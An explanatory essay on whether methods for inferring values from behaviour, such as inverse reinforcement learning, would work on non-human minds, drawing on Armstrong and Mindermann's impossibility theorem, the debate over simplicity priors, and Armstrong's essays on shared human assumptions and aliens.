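# Whether a method for extracting human values would work on other kinds of mind

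## What it means to extract values from a mind

Value extraction means working out what a mind wants, and how strongly, from what it does, what it says, or what goes on inside it. Economists and computer scientists both do this for people. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that both arrived at similar mathematics from separate starting points. The largest real-world application they know of in computer science used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

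Researchers have designed most of these methods with people in mind. Gates, Hamrick and colleagues (2017) argue that they should, because a machine needs rich mathematical models of human cognition if it is to share its users' objectives. If they are right, a method that works well on people works partly because of facts about people. It is then an open question what the same method would return for a crow, an extraterrestrial, a language model, or an agent drawn at random from all possible agents.

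### Data, model and ranking

A value-extraction method has three parts: data about a mind, a model of how that mind's values produce such data, and an output that ranks outcomes by how much the mind values them.

Many kinds of data can be evidence of what a person values. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists comparisons between two options, demonstrations of a task, spoken instructions, a shove that pushes a robot aside, and even the state of a room. A tidy row of shoes by the door, for example, is evidence that somebody wanted it that way. The paper proposes treating each of these as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have spelled out. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that this person preferred a halt to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that the inference is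 only as good as the observer's guess about the options. That guess is harder with an unfamiliar animal, because nobody knows which alternatives it was considering.

People tend to assume a model of how preferences relate to behaviour without noticing. When one neighbour judges what another values, the model may be little more than "she usually picks what she likes". A complete model would be enormous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a full account of how human preferences relate to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Working methods use a simplified model instead.

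People care about many things they never get the chance to act on, so a method for extracting values must infer the rest of someone's values from a limited sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is possible because human values have a generative rational structure. This claim is about humans, and if another mind's wants were unconnected, the method could not infer some of them from others.

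### From policy to reward

Most of the theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is the full rule, possibly involving chance, for what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, assigns numbers to outcomes or actions and represents what the agent values. The agent's total reward is the sum of these numbers over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per time step. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* as the map from the reward function to the policy. This is written p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy, and p describes all the ways in which the agent is rational or irrational.

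Reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function R and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers R from an observed policy π and an assumed planner p. Any combination (p, R) that yields the observed policy is a planner-reward pair, which is one possible way to split the behaviour into what the agent wants and how it pursues it.

The simplest planner takes the best action every time. People do not behave like that, so many methods use *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

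P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

Q(a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it does a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how strongly Q affects the agent's choices. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q.

The formula has several rationales, each with a different interpretation of rare choices. Jeon and colleagues derive it for an agent that settles for a good-enough option, so an inferior choice is a lapse the agent accepts. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation for an agent with limited energy for finding out which action is best. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent makes no mistakes and only looks random because it responds to circumstances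 the observer cannot see.

### Sugar and salt

Suppose a creature faces a jar of sugar and a jar of salt, over and over, and picks sugar 88 per cent of the time. How much more does it value sugar? With two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to

ln(0.88 / 0.12) = β × (value of sugar − value of salt).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing sugar, which comes to about 2. That much is measurement. The value gap depends on what one assumes about the creature:

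| Model of the creature | Value of sugar minus value of salt |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 1, knows which jar is which | 2 |
| Sensitivity 0.5, knows which jar is which | 4 |
| Sensitivity −1: systematically picks what it likes less | −2 |
| Sensitivity 1, believes someone has swapped the jars | −2 |
| Sensitivity 1, thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a swap | 4 |

The data are the same in every row, and only the model of the mind changes.

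Choice data determine only the product of a creature's sensitivity to reward and the gap in reward between its options, so they can't show whether that gap is 2 or 4. This may not matter much for a single creature. Armstrong and Mindermann regard rescaling a reward function as unproblematic, since the order of preference stays the same. But the difference matters when comparing two creatures, because one that loves sugar and one that chooses carefully can make the same choices.

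The minus signs are a worse problem. An observer who goes by the first row will bring the creature sugar, which it likes less if the third or fourth row is true. Behaviour can reveal a false belief, because a creature that learns from tasting should flip its choices after trying both jars. But it can't reveal a contrary chooser, which acts exactly like its ordinary twin in every situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such cases. Excluding the contrary chooser requires what they call a normative assumption, one that selects among planner-reward pairs that no observation of behaviour can tell apart. Standard methods have this assumption built in. The usual definition of Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate give, allows only positive values of β, so an algorithm based on it cannot return minus 2 for a creature that knows which jar is which.

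### Predicting a mind and getting its values right

Every row of the table predicts the same 88 per cent, so a forecaster could use any of them. Accurate prediction is enough for some purposes. Skalse and Abate note that if the goal is to copy a skilled performer, the inferred preferences need not be the performer's true ones as long as they help with the copying. Rawat and Rust describe a case where past behaviour was not enough to make a prediction. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not use past data alone to predict the effects of a lower one. They had to estimate what car owners want in order to work out how they would act under a different tax and whether they would be better off. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* makes a similar distinction between AI systems that imitate people,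 which can at best match them, and systems meant to do better on people's behalf, which need information about what people care about.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values. In their toy case, an agent eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that assumes the agent is time-consistent yields a preference for doughnuts. Their own model allows for agents who abandon their plans when a treat is close, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is only slightly better than chance, and the figure depends on how much random noise one expects, but it favours the opposite conclusion from a simple count of visits.

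Evans and colleagues checked such inferences by asking people. In their first experiment, 120 subjects rated explanations of walks like these and, much like the model, gave the highest ratings to stories about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. This test is reasonable for a human-like walker because people have a lifetime's practice at interpreting one another's behavior. But nobody has reason to trust any panel of judges to assess explanations of how another kind of mind behaves.

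A model's failure to predict behavior is more informative than its success. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do even when the researcher knows their reward, then using it to infer their reward from what they do will not work.

### How far a method is supposed to reach

Asking whether a method "works on other minds" runs together three questions:

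1. Does a method that works on one person also work on the next?
2. Does a method that works on people also work on a different kind of mind?
3. Does it work on every possible agent?

A method that extracts one person's values is most likely to work on another person. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the *Occam's razor* paper, argues that people interpret each other using much the same assumptions. For instance, they often agree on who is angry and on whether drink impairs judgement. A method that captured those assumptions could find anyone's values, whereas knowing one person's values does not tell you another's. A commenter objected that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the values. Armstrong agreed, and said only that he did not think the task was impossible.

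A kind of mind is a class of minds that turn beliefs and values into action in a similar way. Adult humans are one such class, nematode worms another, and language models perhaps a third. A reader of a companion essay, *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, worried that an algorithm that picks human values out of a simulated brain will "do worse on other types of mind". A method's success with human subjects is weak evidence that it will work on crows until somebody works out which features of humans it relied on.

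The class of all possible agents is much larger and includes the contrary chooser, which neither evolution nor training seems likely to produce. So a proof that no method works on every agent doesn't rule out a method that works on crows. Armstrong himself calls the problem of learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

### Where minds differ

Minds differ most obviously in how they plan. Evans and colleagues imagine two agents, Alice and Beth, who have similar tastes and would both rather eat at the vegetarian café than at the doughnut shop. Alice takes the short route past the doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A method that models only Alice's kind of planning is liable to infer Beth's values incorrectly.

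Beliefs matter just as much, as the swapped jars show. One commenter on Armstrong's alien essay observed that ants like sugar, but nobody expects every ant within ten miles to set off for a spill on the countertop. The reply was that "the assumptions pile up", because an observer has to work out whether an ant doesn't know about the sugar, doesn't care about it, or can't form a complete plan to reach it.

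Time preference also complicates the inference. An agent that discounts the future hyperbolically takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. People behave somewhat like this, but most inverse reinforcement learning uses a constant discount rate. The analyst must assume or fit that rate, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, and a rate fitted to humans might be a poor guess for an animal that lives six weeks.

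A single ranking of values also assumes that a single agent does the ranking. In the discussion under Shah's essay, one participant distinguishes his considered life goals from the wants his behaviour would reveal, such as esteem and comfort, and says he identifies with the goals. If one person can be divided in this way, an ant colony may be even more divided. The discussion also covers the possibility that different life experiences, or the same arguments in a different order, might leave a person with different values. Shah replies that anyone who believes this has good reason to doubt that there is one true utility function.

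Last, some minds report on themselves. People and language models do this a great deal, while worms don't do it at all, but an observer still needs a theory of when these reports are sincere. Armstrong's imagined alien visitor misjudges when humans are sincere because it trusts what they say in public and when they are very emotional.

### The main answers

Armstrong's essays explore the view that people can infer each other's values because they share assumptions as members of one species, and that those assumptions may fail for other kinds of mind. Others hold that a single definition of values, made without reference to any species, fits every agent. A method might also look inside the mind, since two algorithms can produce the same actions and still differ internally, as Armstrong sketches in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*. Interpretationist philosophers doubt that there is any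 hidden fact to find, because they hold that a mind's values are whatever makes the best overall sense of it. An explicit theory may also be unnecessary if a learning system can learn to infer values from enough examples of minds whose values are already clear.

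## The argument that behaviour alone never reveals values

Armstrong and Mindermann presented the best-known negative result about value extraction in 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values. They then argue that preferring simple explanations, which solves this problem in most other kinds of inference, does not help here. The theorem is sound and covers every agent, human or not. The argument about simplicity combines some proofs with a conjecture about people, and critics have mostly challenged the conjecture.

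### An observer who has already seen everything

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer far more information than any real observer has. The agent acts in a world with a list of states, a finite list of actions, and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Its policy names one action for every state, and its reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The observer knows the world and the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, so it would learn nothing from watching further. The agent has no memory and never randomises, but this is only for convenience, since its history can be included in the description of the state.

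The remaining task is to choose among planner-reward pairs. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π. By Theorem 1, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also establishes that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. Observing behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could never have produced that behaviour.

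Suppose a creature finds food once and can eat it or leave it. Its reward may favour eating, favour leaving, or favour neither. A planner is a rule that gives one action for each of these three rewards, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 8 × 3 = 24 planner-reward pairs. If the creature eats, 12 pairs remain possible, four for each reward. An observer who began by treating all 24 pairs as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about what the creature wants.

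If we also assume that the creature never picks the option it likes less, only two of the eight planners qualify and only three compatible pairs remain. The creature prefers eating in two of them and doesn't care in the third, so the assumption rules out a preference for leaving. This is a normative assumption, like the one that excluded the contrary chooser of sugar and salt. Such assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

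They also put the point in terms of probability. The chance of seeing policy π from an agent with reward function R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over every planner p.

This cannot be calculated until somebody states P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence. They see this as an example of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

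### The price of guessing

An observer who cannot identify the reward function might still hope to act cautiously and do little harm. The standard measure of harm is *regret*, the gap between the best total reward anyone could have obtained and the total that a given policy obtains:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

Here π is the policy of whoever acts on the agent's behalf. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017, for agents with a corrupted reward signal, that every policy has some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to unknown planners.

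The half comes from comparing R, the reward function that gives the worst possible regret, with its negative, −R. A policy that earns 5 under R earns −5 under −R. For any policy, the regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals available under R, which is the worst possible regret. At least one of the two regrets must be half of that or more, and by Theorem 1 the observer can't rule out either reward function.

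In the eating case, suppose one option is worth +1 to the creature and the other −1. Choosing the wrong one for it leaves it 2 worse off than choosing the right one. Tossing a coin leaves it 1 worse off on average, whichever option is better, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss. So even an observer with full knowledge of the creature's behaviour can guarantee it no better result than tossing a coin would.

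In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop a method for a milder version of this problem. They collect all the reward functions that fit the feedback, called the feasible set, and look for the course of action that does best under the least favourable reward function in the set. This is sensible when feedback has made the set small. When the planner is unknown, the set contains every reward function, and applying their principle to the eating case means choosing the coin.

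A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt's version, and advised them to put more weight on simplicity, where the reviewer saw the new insight. That seems right about who deserves credit for the theorem, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem itself.

### Why more environments do not help

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also fails to pin down a unique reward function, but its ambiguity is of a kind that better experiments can reduce. Suppose the observer knows how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for that case, which is that behaviour in a fixed world determines the reward function up to a term of the form

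Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state),

where γ is the discount per time step and Φ attaches an arbitrary number to each state. The agent in effect collects Φ(s) when it acts in state s, having paid the same amount, discounted, to arrive there. These payments cancel along any route and leave only a constant set by the starting point, so they never change which route is best.

However, the correction term depends on where actions lead. If the world's dynamics change so that the same actions lead elsewhere, a false reward function that fitted before will usually stop fitting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics can remove this ambiguity, except for the choice of zero point and scale.

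This remedy fails when the planner is unknown. The contrary chooser will climb a fence to reach something it hates, just as its ordinary counterpart will climb one to reach something it loves. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R) in every possible environment.

Less perverse agents have the same problem. A commenter on Armstrong's short essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. The person may be drinking coffee despite preferring not to depend on it. Or their mistake may be abstaining from heroin, since they would eagerly keep taking it after a first dose. Both explanations fit the same behaviour if each is paired with a suitable account of the person's irrationality. However, an assistant that accepted the first would help the person cut down on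 coffee, while one that accepted the second would give them heroin.

### Three pairs that fit anything

Theorem 1 shows that bad explanations exist, but they might all be so contrived that nobody need worry about them. Armstrong and Mindermann answer by building three that are not contrived at all. They call these pairs *degenerate*, and for the creature that eats they look like this:

| Pair | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving | Planner | Regret |
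|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are | 0 |

All three planners output "eat". On the greedy reading one should feed the creature, on the anti-greedy reading one should keep food away from it, and on the indifferent reading nothing anyone does matters to it. (The paper gives the anti-greedy regret as −1, but its own formula yields +1.)

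The same construction works for a whole human life. If a reward function gives 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to every alternative, a greedy planner reproduces the life exactly. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong points out that, on this reading, every decision any of us has ever made was the best one available. Reversing all the signs makes every decision the worst one available.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

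Scientists constantly face a version of this problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They deal with it by preferring simple theories. *Kolmogorov complexity* makes that preference exact by defining an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. A string of a million zeros is simple because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Under the usual simplicity prior, an explanation's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

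Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, under this rule, the three degenerate pairs can't do much worse than a sensible account of the agent.

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the policy, whatever it turns out to be.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy.
3. Turn the policy into a planner that always returns it, or into a reward function that scores 1 for following it.
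4. Attach a trivial partner: a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that takes the highest-scoring action.

Every step is a short instruction in an ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if it needs at most c extra bits for any of these conversions, and for flipping the signs of a pair. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. If the simplest pair took a million bits and c were 100, each of the three degenerate pairs would take at most 1,000,100 bits.

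The sign flip also applies to the correct account of an agent, however complicated. If that account is (p, R), then (−p, −R) is also compatible with the policy, has exactly opposite values, and differs in complexity by at most c bits.

These results depend on the choice of language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the correct account of human values is the single character "0" and every rival is immensely long. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask only for a c that seems intuitively low. The reviewer who questioned the regret theorem complained of an earlier draft that the constant might be large and that the number of equally simple pairs grows exponentially with it. The complaint is fair,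 because an extra 100 bits looks negligible beside a million but makes an explanation about 10³⁰ times less probable under the simplicity prior.

The complaint is weaker against the sign flip. The difference in program length there may be only a few bits, and it isn't guaranteed to favour the right answer, because a program that searches for the lowest number is as short as one that searches for the highest.

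Some readers proposed penalising computing time as well as length, because a finite mind has to run quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in an appendix that this would not count against the indifferent pair, whose planner runs the policy once and never uses the reward. The greedy pair looks slower because it must test each possible action. However, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner with access to the reward function's source code can extract the policy and run it directly. Another proposal was to require the planner and reward to be about equally complex. A pair that works like the indifferent pair in half of all states and the greedy pair in the other half would meet this requirement.

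Rohin Shah has a narrower doubt. In a preface to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* he observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine-learning engineers actually use. He still finds it suggestive, and in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) he described some evidence of his own. Shah and three co-authors simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence in small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to infer planner and reward together. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so this tested a practical kind of simplicity. With no further assumptions, acting on the rewards the network inferred earned about zero on average, the same as acting on a random reward function would have. These were toy worlds, but the failure is what the theorem would lead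 one to expect.

### Is the right answer complicated?

The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but simplicity favours them over the true pair only if the true pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They can't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" account of human values, and anyone who had that definition could search for the account that satisfied it.

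Their main argument concerns how detailed human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human values has to state how strong this effect is in each situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, and their regret is the same in every state.

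They also argue that much of this detail comes from whoever is judging the behaviour, not from the behaviour itself. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a famous betting puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. If judgements arise this way, a "reasonable" split of a person's policy also reflects the judge. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

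### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts the proofs but rejects the support for the conjecture. He points out that the intended pair's complexity should be compared with that of the simplest way of generating the policy. Human behaviour comes from a huge and messy neural network, so the simplest way of generating it must be complicated too. The intended pair could be that simplest way, a possibility he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The proofs are consistent with this hypothesis. The degenerate pairs contain a copy of the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy generates it from the person's real planner and real reward, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer.

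He then applies the argument to physics. Physicists want to split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this too can be done in degenerate ways. In one, the universe begins as an empty void and a single law lists everything that happens afterwards. In another, the initial conditions contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Describing either split takes only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating the history. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history lacks, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

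Armstrong replies that the intended pair has to be more complex than a degenerate one because it also contains the person's biases. The intended pair yields the person's behaviour and a long, irregular table of how far the person falls short in each situation, while a degenerate pair yields the same behaviour and a blank table. He compares them to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture. If one file also unpacks to a second picture that is intricate and at least partly unrelated to the first, that file has to be bigger.

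Kokotajlo answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the planner and the reward, the table of biases can be derived from them with very little extra code, and the second picture is related to the first. Armstrong concedes that a simple route from behaviour to biases might exist, but says that somebody has to produce it and that the failure to find one so far counts against its existence.

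Kokotajlo is right that the three arguments do not establish the conjecture. They would have to show that the shortest program for human behaviour does not work through anything we would recognise as wants, and none of them shows this. The conjecture still looks like a good guess about people, and Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough to identify their values. He expects a mature science of the brain to explain behaviour with many components, and people to argue over which ones count as the person's values. Another participant in the debate would be "astonished" if humans had a reward in their heads that drives what they do.

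The hypothesis is more plausible for some artificial agents. A conventional chess program consists of a scoring function and a search procedure, and the shortest program that reproduces its moves may well contain both. Choosing the simplest explanation might come close to the right answer for that kind of mind, but it still wouldn't rule out an equivalent program that reverses the scores and searches for the lowest one.

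The comparison with physics is weaker than it first appears. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer who believed this theory would build the same satellites, so nobody needs to refute it. But two value systems can predict the same behaviour and still justify opposite actions. Kokotajlo replies that physicists want to know not only what will happen but also what would have happened under other conditions, and that a bad split into laws and initial conditions will get this wrong. But physicists can often set up those conditions and test the answer, whereas the observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in every situation and has no experiment left to run.

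### What the theorem implies about other minds

Inferring values from behaviour always requires some assumption about how values become behaviour, whether the subject is a person, a worm or a language model. This would hold even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, because the observer would still have to assume simplicity to select the right pair. Shah similarly told Filan that everyone has to rely somewhat on simplicity or reasonableness, since otherwise we couldn't even rule out an invisible god who will switch off the sun tomorrow. Other inferences need an assumption too, but for value extraction the usual one doesn't seem to be enough.

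In the eating case, a single rule supplied most of what the observer needed to assume beyond behaviour. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thinks people would need little more. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he argues that this one choice is reason enough to discard the anti-rational reading of him and many other readings. Armstrong agrees that a bit or two of information eliminates the degenerate pairs, but he expects slightly less degenerate ones to replace them, and more after those, until the observer has written out human values by hand. Neither has proved his view, and the theorem doesn't establish how much an observer must assume.

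The theorem also does not settle whether different kinds of mind need different assumptions. It implies that if two agents behave identically in every possible situation but want different things, any method that uses behaviour alone must be wrong about at least one of them. Such pairs exist among all possible agents, but the theorem does not show whether evolution or engineering has ever produced one. One participant in the Kokotajlo debate makes a similar distinction. He suggests that we could not work out the values of a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but that with an alien from our own universe we could use what we know about how it probably evolved and what it appears to say about its values. Armstrong answers that an observer would still have to decide whether the alien was telling the truth.

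Facts about a mind's origin can help identify its values, but this approach doesn't carry over well to other kinds of mind. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. The agent may have wanted the first button all along, with the switch overriding its will, or it may have wanted the second all along, with the switch freeing it to act. Or the switch may change what it wants. All three readings remain open even though Armstrong supplies the agent's full algorithm. One reader objected that the answer depends on whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. On this view, a switch that does so has damaged the agent, and the first button is the one it wants. This is a normative assumption that is reasonable for an animal, but it gives no answer for a machine that never evolved.

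People, like any other observer, cannot work out someone's values from behaviour alone. Yet most people find it obvious what others want, as Armstrong admits in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and that they did not learn these assumptions by watching one another.

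## The view that people can read people but might misread aliens

Armstrong thinks human values can be learned in practice, despite the theorem, because people share assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. He doubts that people could use these assumptions to read an alien, or that an alien could read people. His case about people is fairly good, but the one about aliens rests mostly on a thought experiment, and one of his own arguments weakens it.

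### Money or Bob

Many readers find agents that get everything backwards too silly to worry about, so Armstrong looked for a realistic example. *Poker example* describes a case that Xavier O'Rourke devised. Alice and Bob are the only players left in a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, which lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice, who can't afford to raise again, must call or fold.

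Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to hold that exact pair, or she may have concluded from his confident play that he does. She may want money, or she may want to take Bob home, in which case she would like to lose as much as she can, hoping that winning will put him in a good mood.

| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the straight flush |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Calls | Folds |
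| Alice wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, she may want money and expect to win, or want Bob's favor and expect to lose. Her choice rules out two of the four combinations of motive and belief, but either motive and either belief is still possible.

The rest of the evening might not settle the matter either. If Alice mainly wants money, she might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize. If she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard all night because she thought he would rather win against a worthy opponent. Asking her is also unreliable, because people have strong reasons to lie about both sexual interest and poker strategy. One commenter adds that Alice may not know what she wants, and that if she ends up with Bob, she may decide she wanted him all along.

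This shows only that the evidence could be weak. If Alice had a third option, such as a raise meant to scare Bob into folding, her choices would be more informative. Armstrong answers that the observer must then consider more beliefs about how Bob will react, and more motives, such as a dislike of risk or a mix of both desires. But in *Figuring out what Alice wants* he accepts that the uncertainty doesn't really last. The two Alices would respond differently to Bob's flirting, confide different things to their closest friends, and play differently after a glimpse of his cards.

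### Non-human Alice

Why does that further evidence persuade anyone? Suppose Alice ignores Bob's flirting, tells her best friend that she came for the cash, and folds as soon as she glimpses the straight flush. Almost everyone would say that she wants money. But the theorem shows that a possible agent could behave exactly as Alice does in every situation and want Bob. This agent would be consistently failing to pursue what she wants when she snubs him.

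Armstrong calls such agents perfectly plausible and says they merely don't fit our models of what a human is. "Perfectly plausible" seems too generous, since he describes no process that would produce one. But the example does show that people who infer Alice's motives from her evening rely on an easily missed premise about what sort of creature she is, and that they would need a different premise to read her non-human double.

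### What people have in common

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* applies the idea to clickbait. To remove clickbait from a company's feeds, programmers collect examples, train a neural network on how people engage with them, label the clear cases among the posts it finds, and train it again. They would use much the same process to find photographs of dogs. But clickbait is roughly whatever people will click on and wouldn't ultimately want to see, so the programmers must use their own assumptions to judge other people's preferences each time they label a post. Armstrong thinks this is largely legitimate, because evolution has given people very similar assumptions, at least compared with two random agents. A reader compared the procedure to trial by jury, where a court consults human opinion directly because written law only approximates it.

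Armstrong also warns the programmers against extrapolating too far from the shared assumptions. He regards these assumptions as a series of evolutionary kludges, so he expects a system that does this to go wrong in unfamiliar settings and to need patching with more assumptions.

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong says that people read each other with an empathy module, which they also wrongly apply to the wind, the stars and the stock market. Weakening the module would reduce those errors but increase errors about people. He infers that it is a product of human evolution, not of pure logic, and that humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives "no matter how much information either of us had".

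That last step goes further than the evidence. Someone who calls the wind angry has detected an agent where there is none, but they might still read a real agent's wants correctly. A commenter points out that people learn to read animals reasonably well once they get used to the animals' tells, and that traders have long dealt successfully with distant civilisations. Both sides of that trade were human, so Armstrong would expect it to succeed. The animals are better evidence against him, though someone would have to check that people read them correctly and don't just feel that they do.

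Another commenter doubts that reading motives depends on empathy at all, arguing that a prison guard who has stopped seeing the inmates as people can still tell when one is trying to escape. Armstrong replies that failing to see others as people distorts judgement as well as feeling, since people tend to see rival groups as united and deliberately evil when those groups are neither.

### One key for every human

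Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people use to interpret each other and giving them to a machine, which could then work out the values of Alice, Bob and everybody else.

One reader strengthens the objection that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the values. The reader argues that any record of people judging each other is part of human behaviour, and the theorem already assumes the observer knows all of that behaviour. So the proposal may save a lot of work, as the original objector accepts, without making the problem any easier in principle.

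Armstrong hopes to extract people's values by looking inside their heads. People build mental models of situations and label some outcomes in them as better than others. In the discussion reproduced with *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls a labelled model a proto-preference. An observer who could find these labels would have information that behaviour doesn't contain. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives the example of poker-playing algorithms that act alike but pursue different goals, which an observer can tell apart by looking inside them.

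The objector replies that neuroscience can't do this and isn't close, and that somebody would still have to decide which labels belong to the person. For example, while I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model with your labels in it. Armstrong admits that the neuroscience is mostly science fiction for now, but the objector still calls this the approach to value learning that he is most optimistic about. Shared assumptions mean the problem has to be solved only once instead of billions of times, but they don't supply that solution.

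The two also disagree about whether the shared assumptions could be wrong. Armstrong says the assumptions are part of the definition of human values, which don't exist separately in the world to be discovered. The objector describes a case in which a person thinks someone else has one set of values but would, on reflection, credit them with another. A machine that copied the person's initial judgement would serve the wrong values. Another commenter suggests copying the procedure behind the judgement instead, and running it long enough to reach the conclusion the person would have reached on reflection. This would work if the procedure improves with more thinking, but nobody in the discussion shows that it does.

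In a brief comment, one author writes that people probably model each other by simulation, so the assumption they share may amount to little more than "humans are humans". This matters more for other minds than he seems to intend, because if the rule is to assume that another creature works as you do, it will succeed within any species whose members are alike and fail between species that differ.

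### An alien tries to read humans

The argument about aliens began under *Are there alternative to solving value transfer*, an essay on whether a machine could serve people by asking them what they prefer instead of learning all their values. The essay argues that asking also requires understanding people. For example, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is normally a pointless question but becomes vital when a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall.

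A commenter thought that a well-meaning human could help even an alien, making some mistakes but causing no catastrophe. He made an exception for aliens with very odd values, such as one for whom a single spoken word would create the worst possible universe. Armstrong disagreed, saying that without an alien theory of mind, the helper is "just projecting human assumptions" onto what the alien does and says. The reply was that the helper should learn the alien theory of mind first and be very conservative until she had. Rohin Shah then asked whether such a theory could really be unlearnable for someone very intelligent.

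Armstrong illustrates the problem in reverse by imagining an alien, Alice, who studies humans. She notices that people speak differently in public than in private, and differently when emotional than when calm. She concludes that they are sincere in public and under strong emotion, because her own species behaves similarly.

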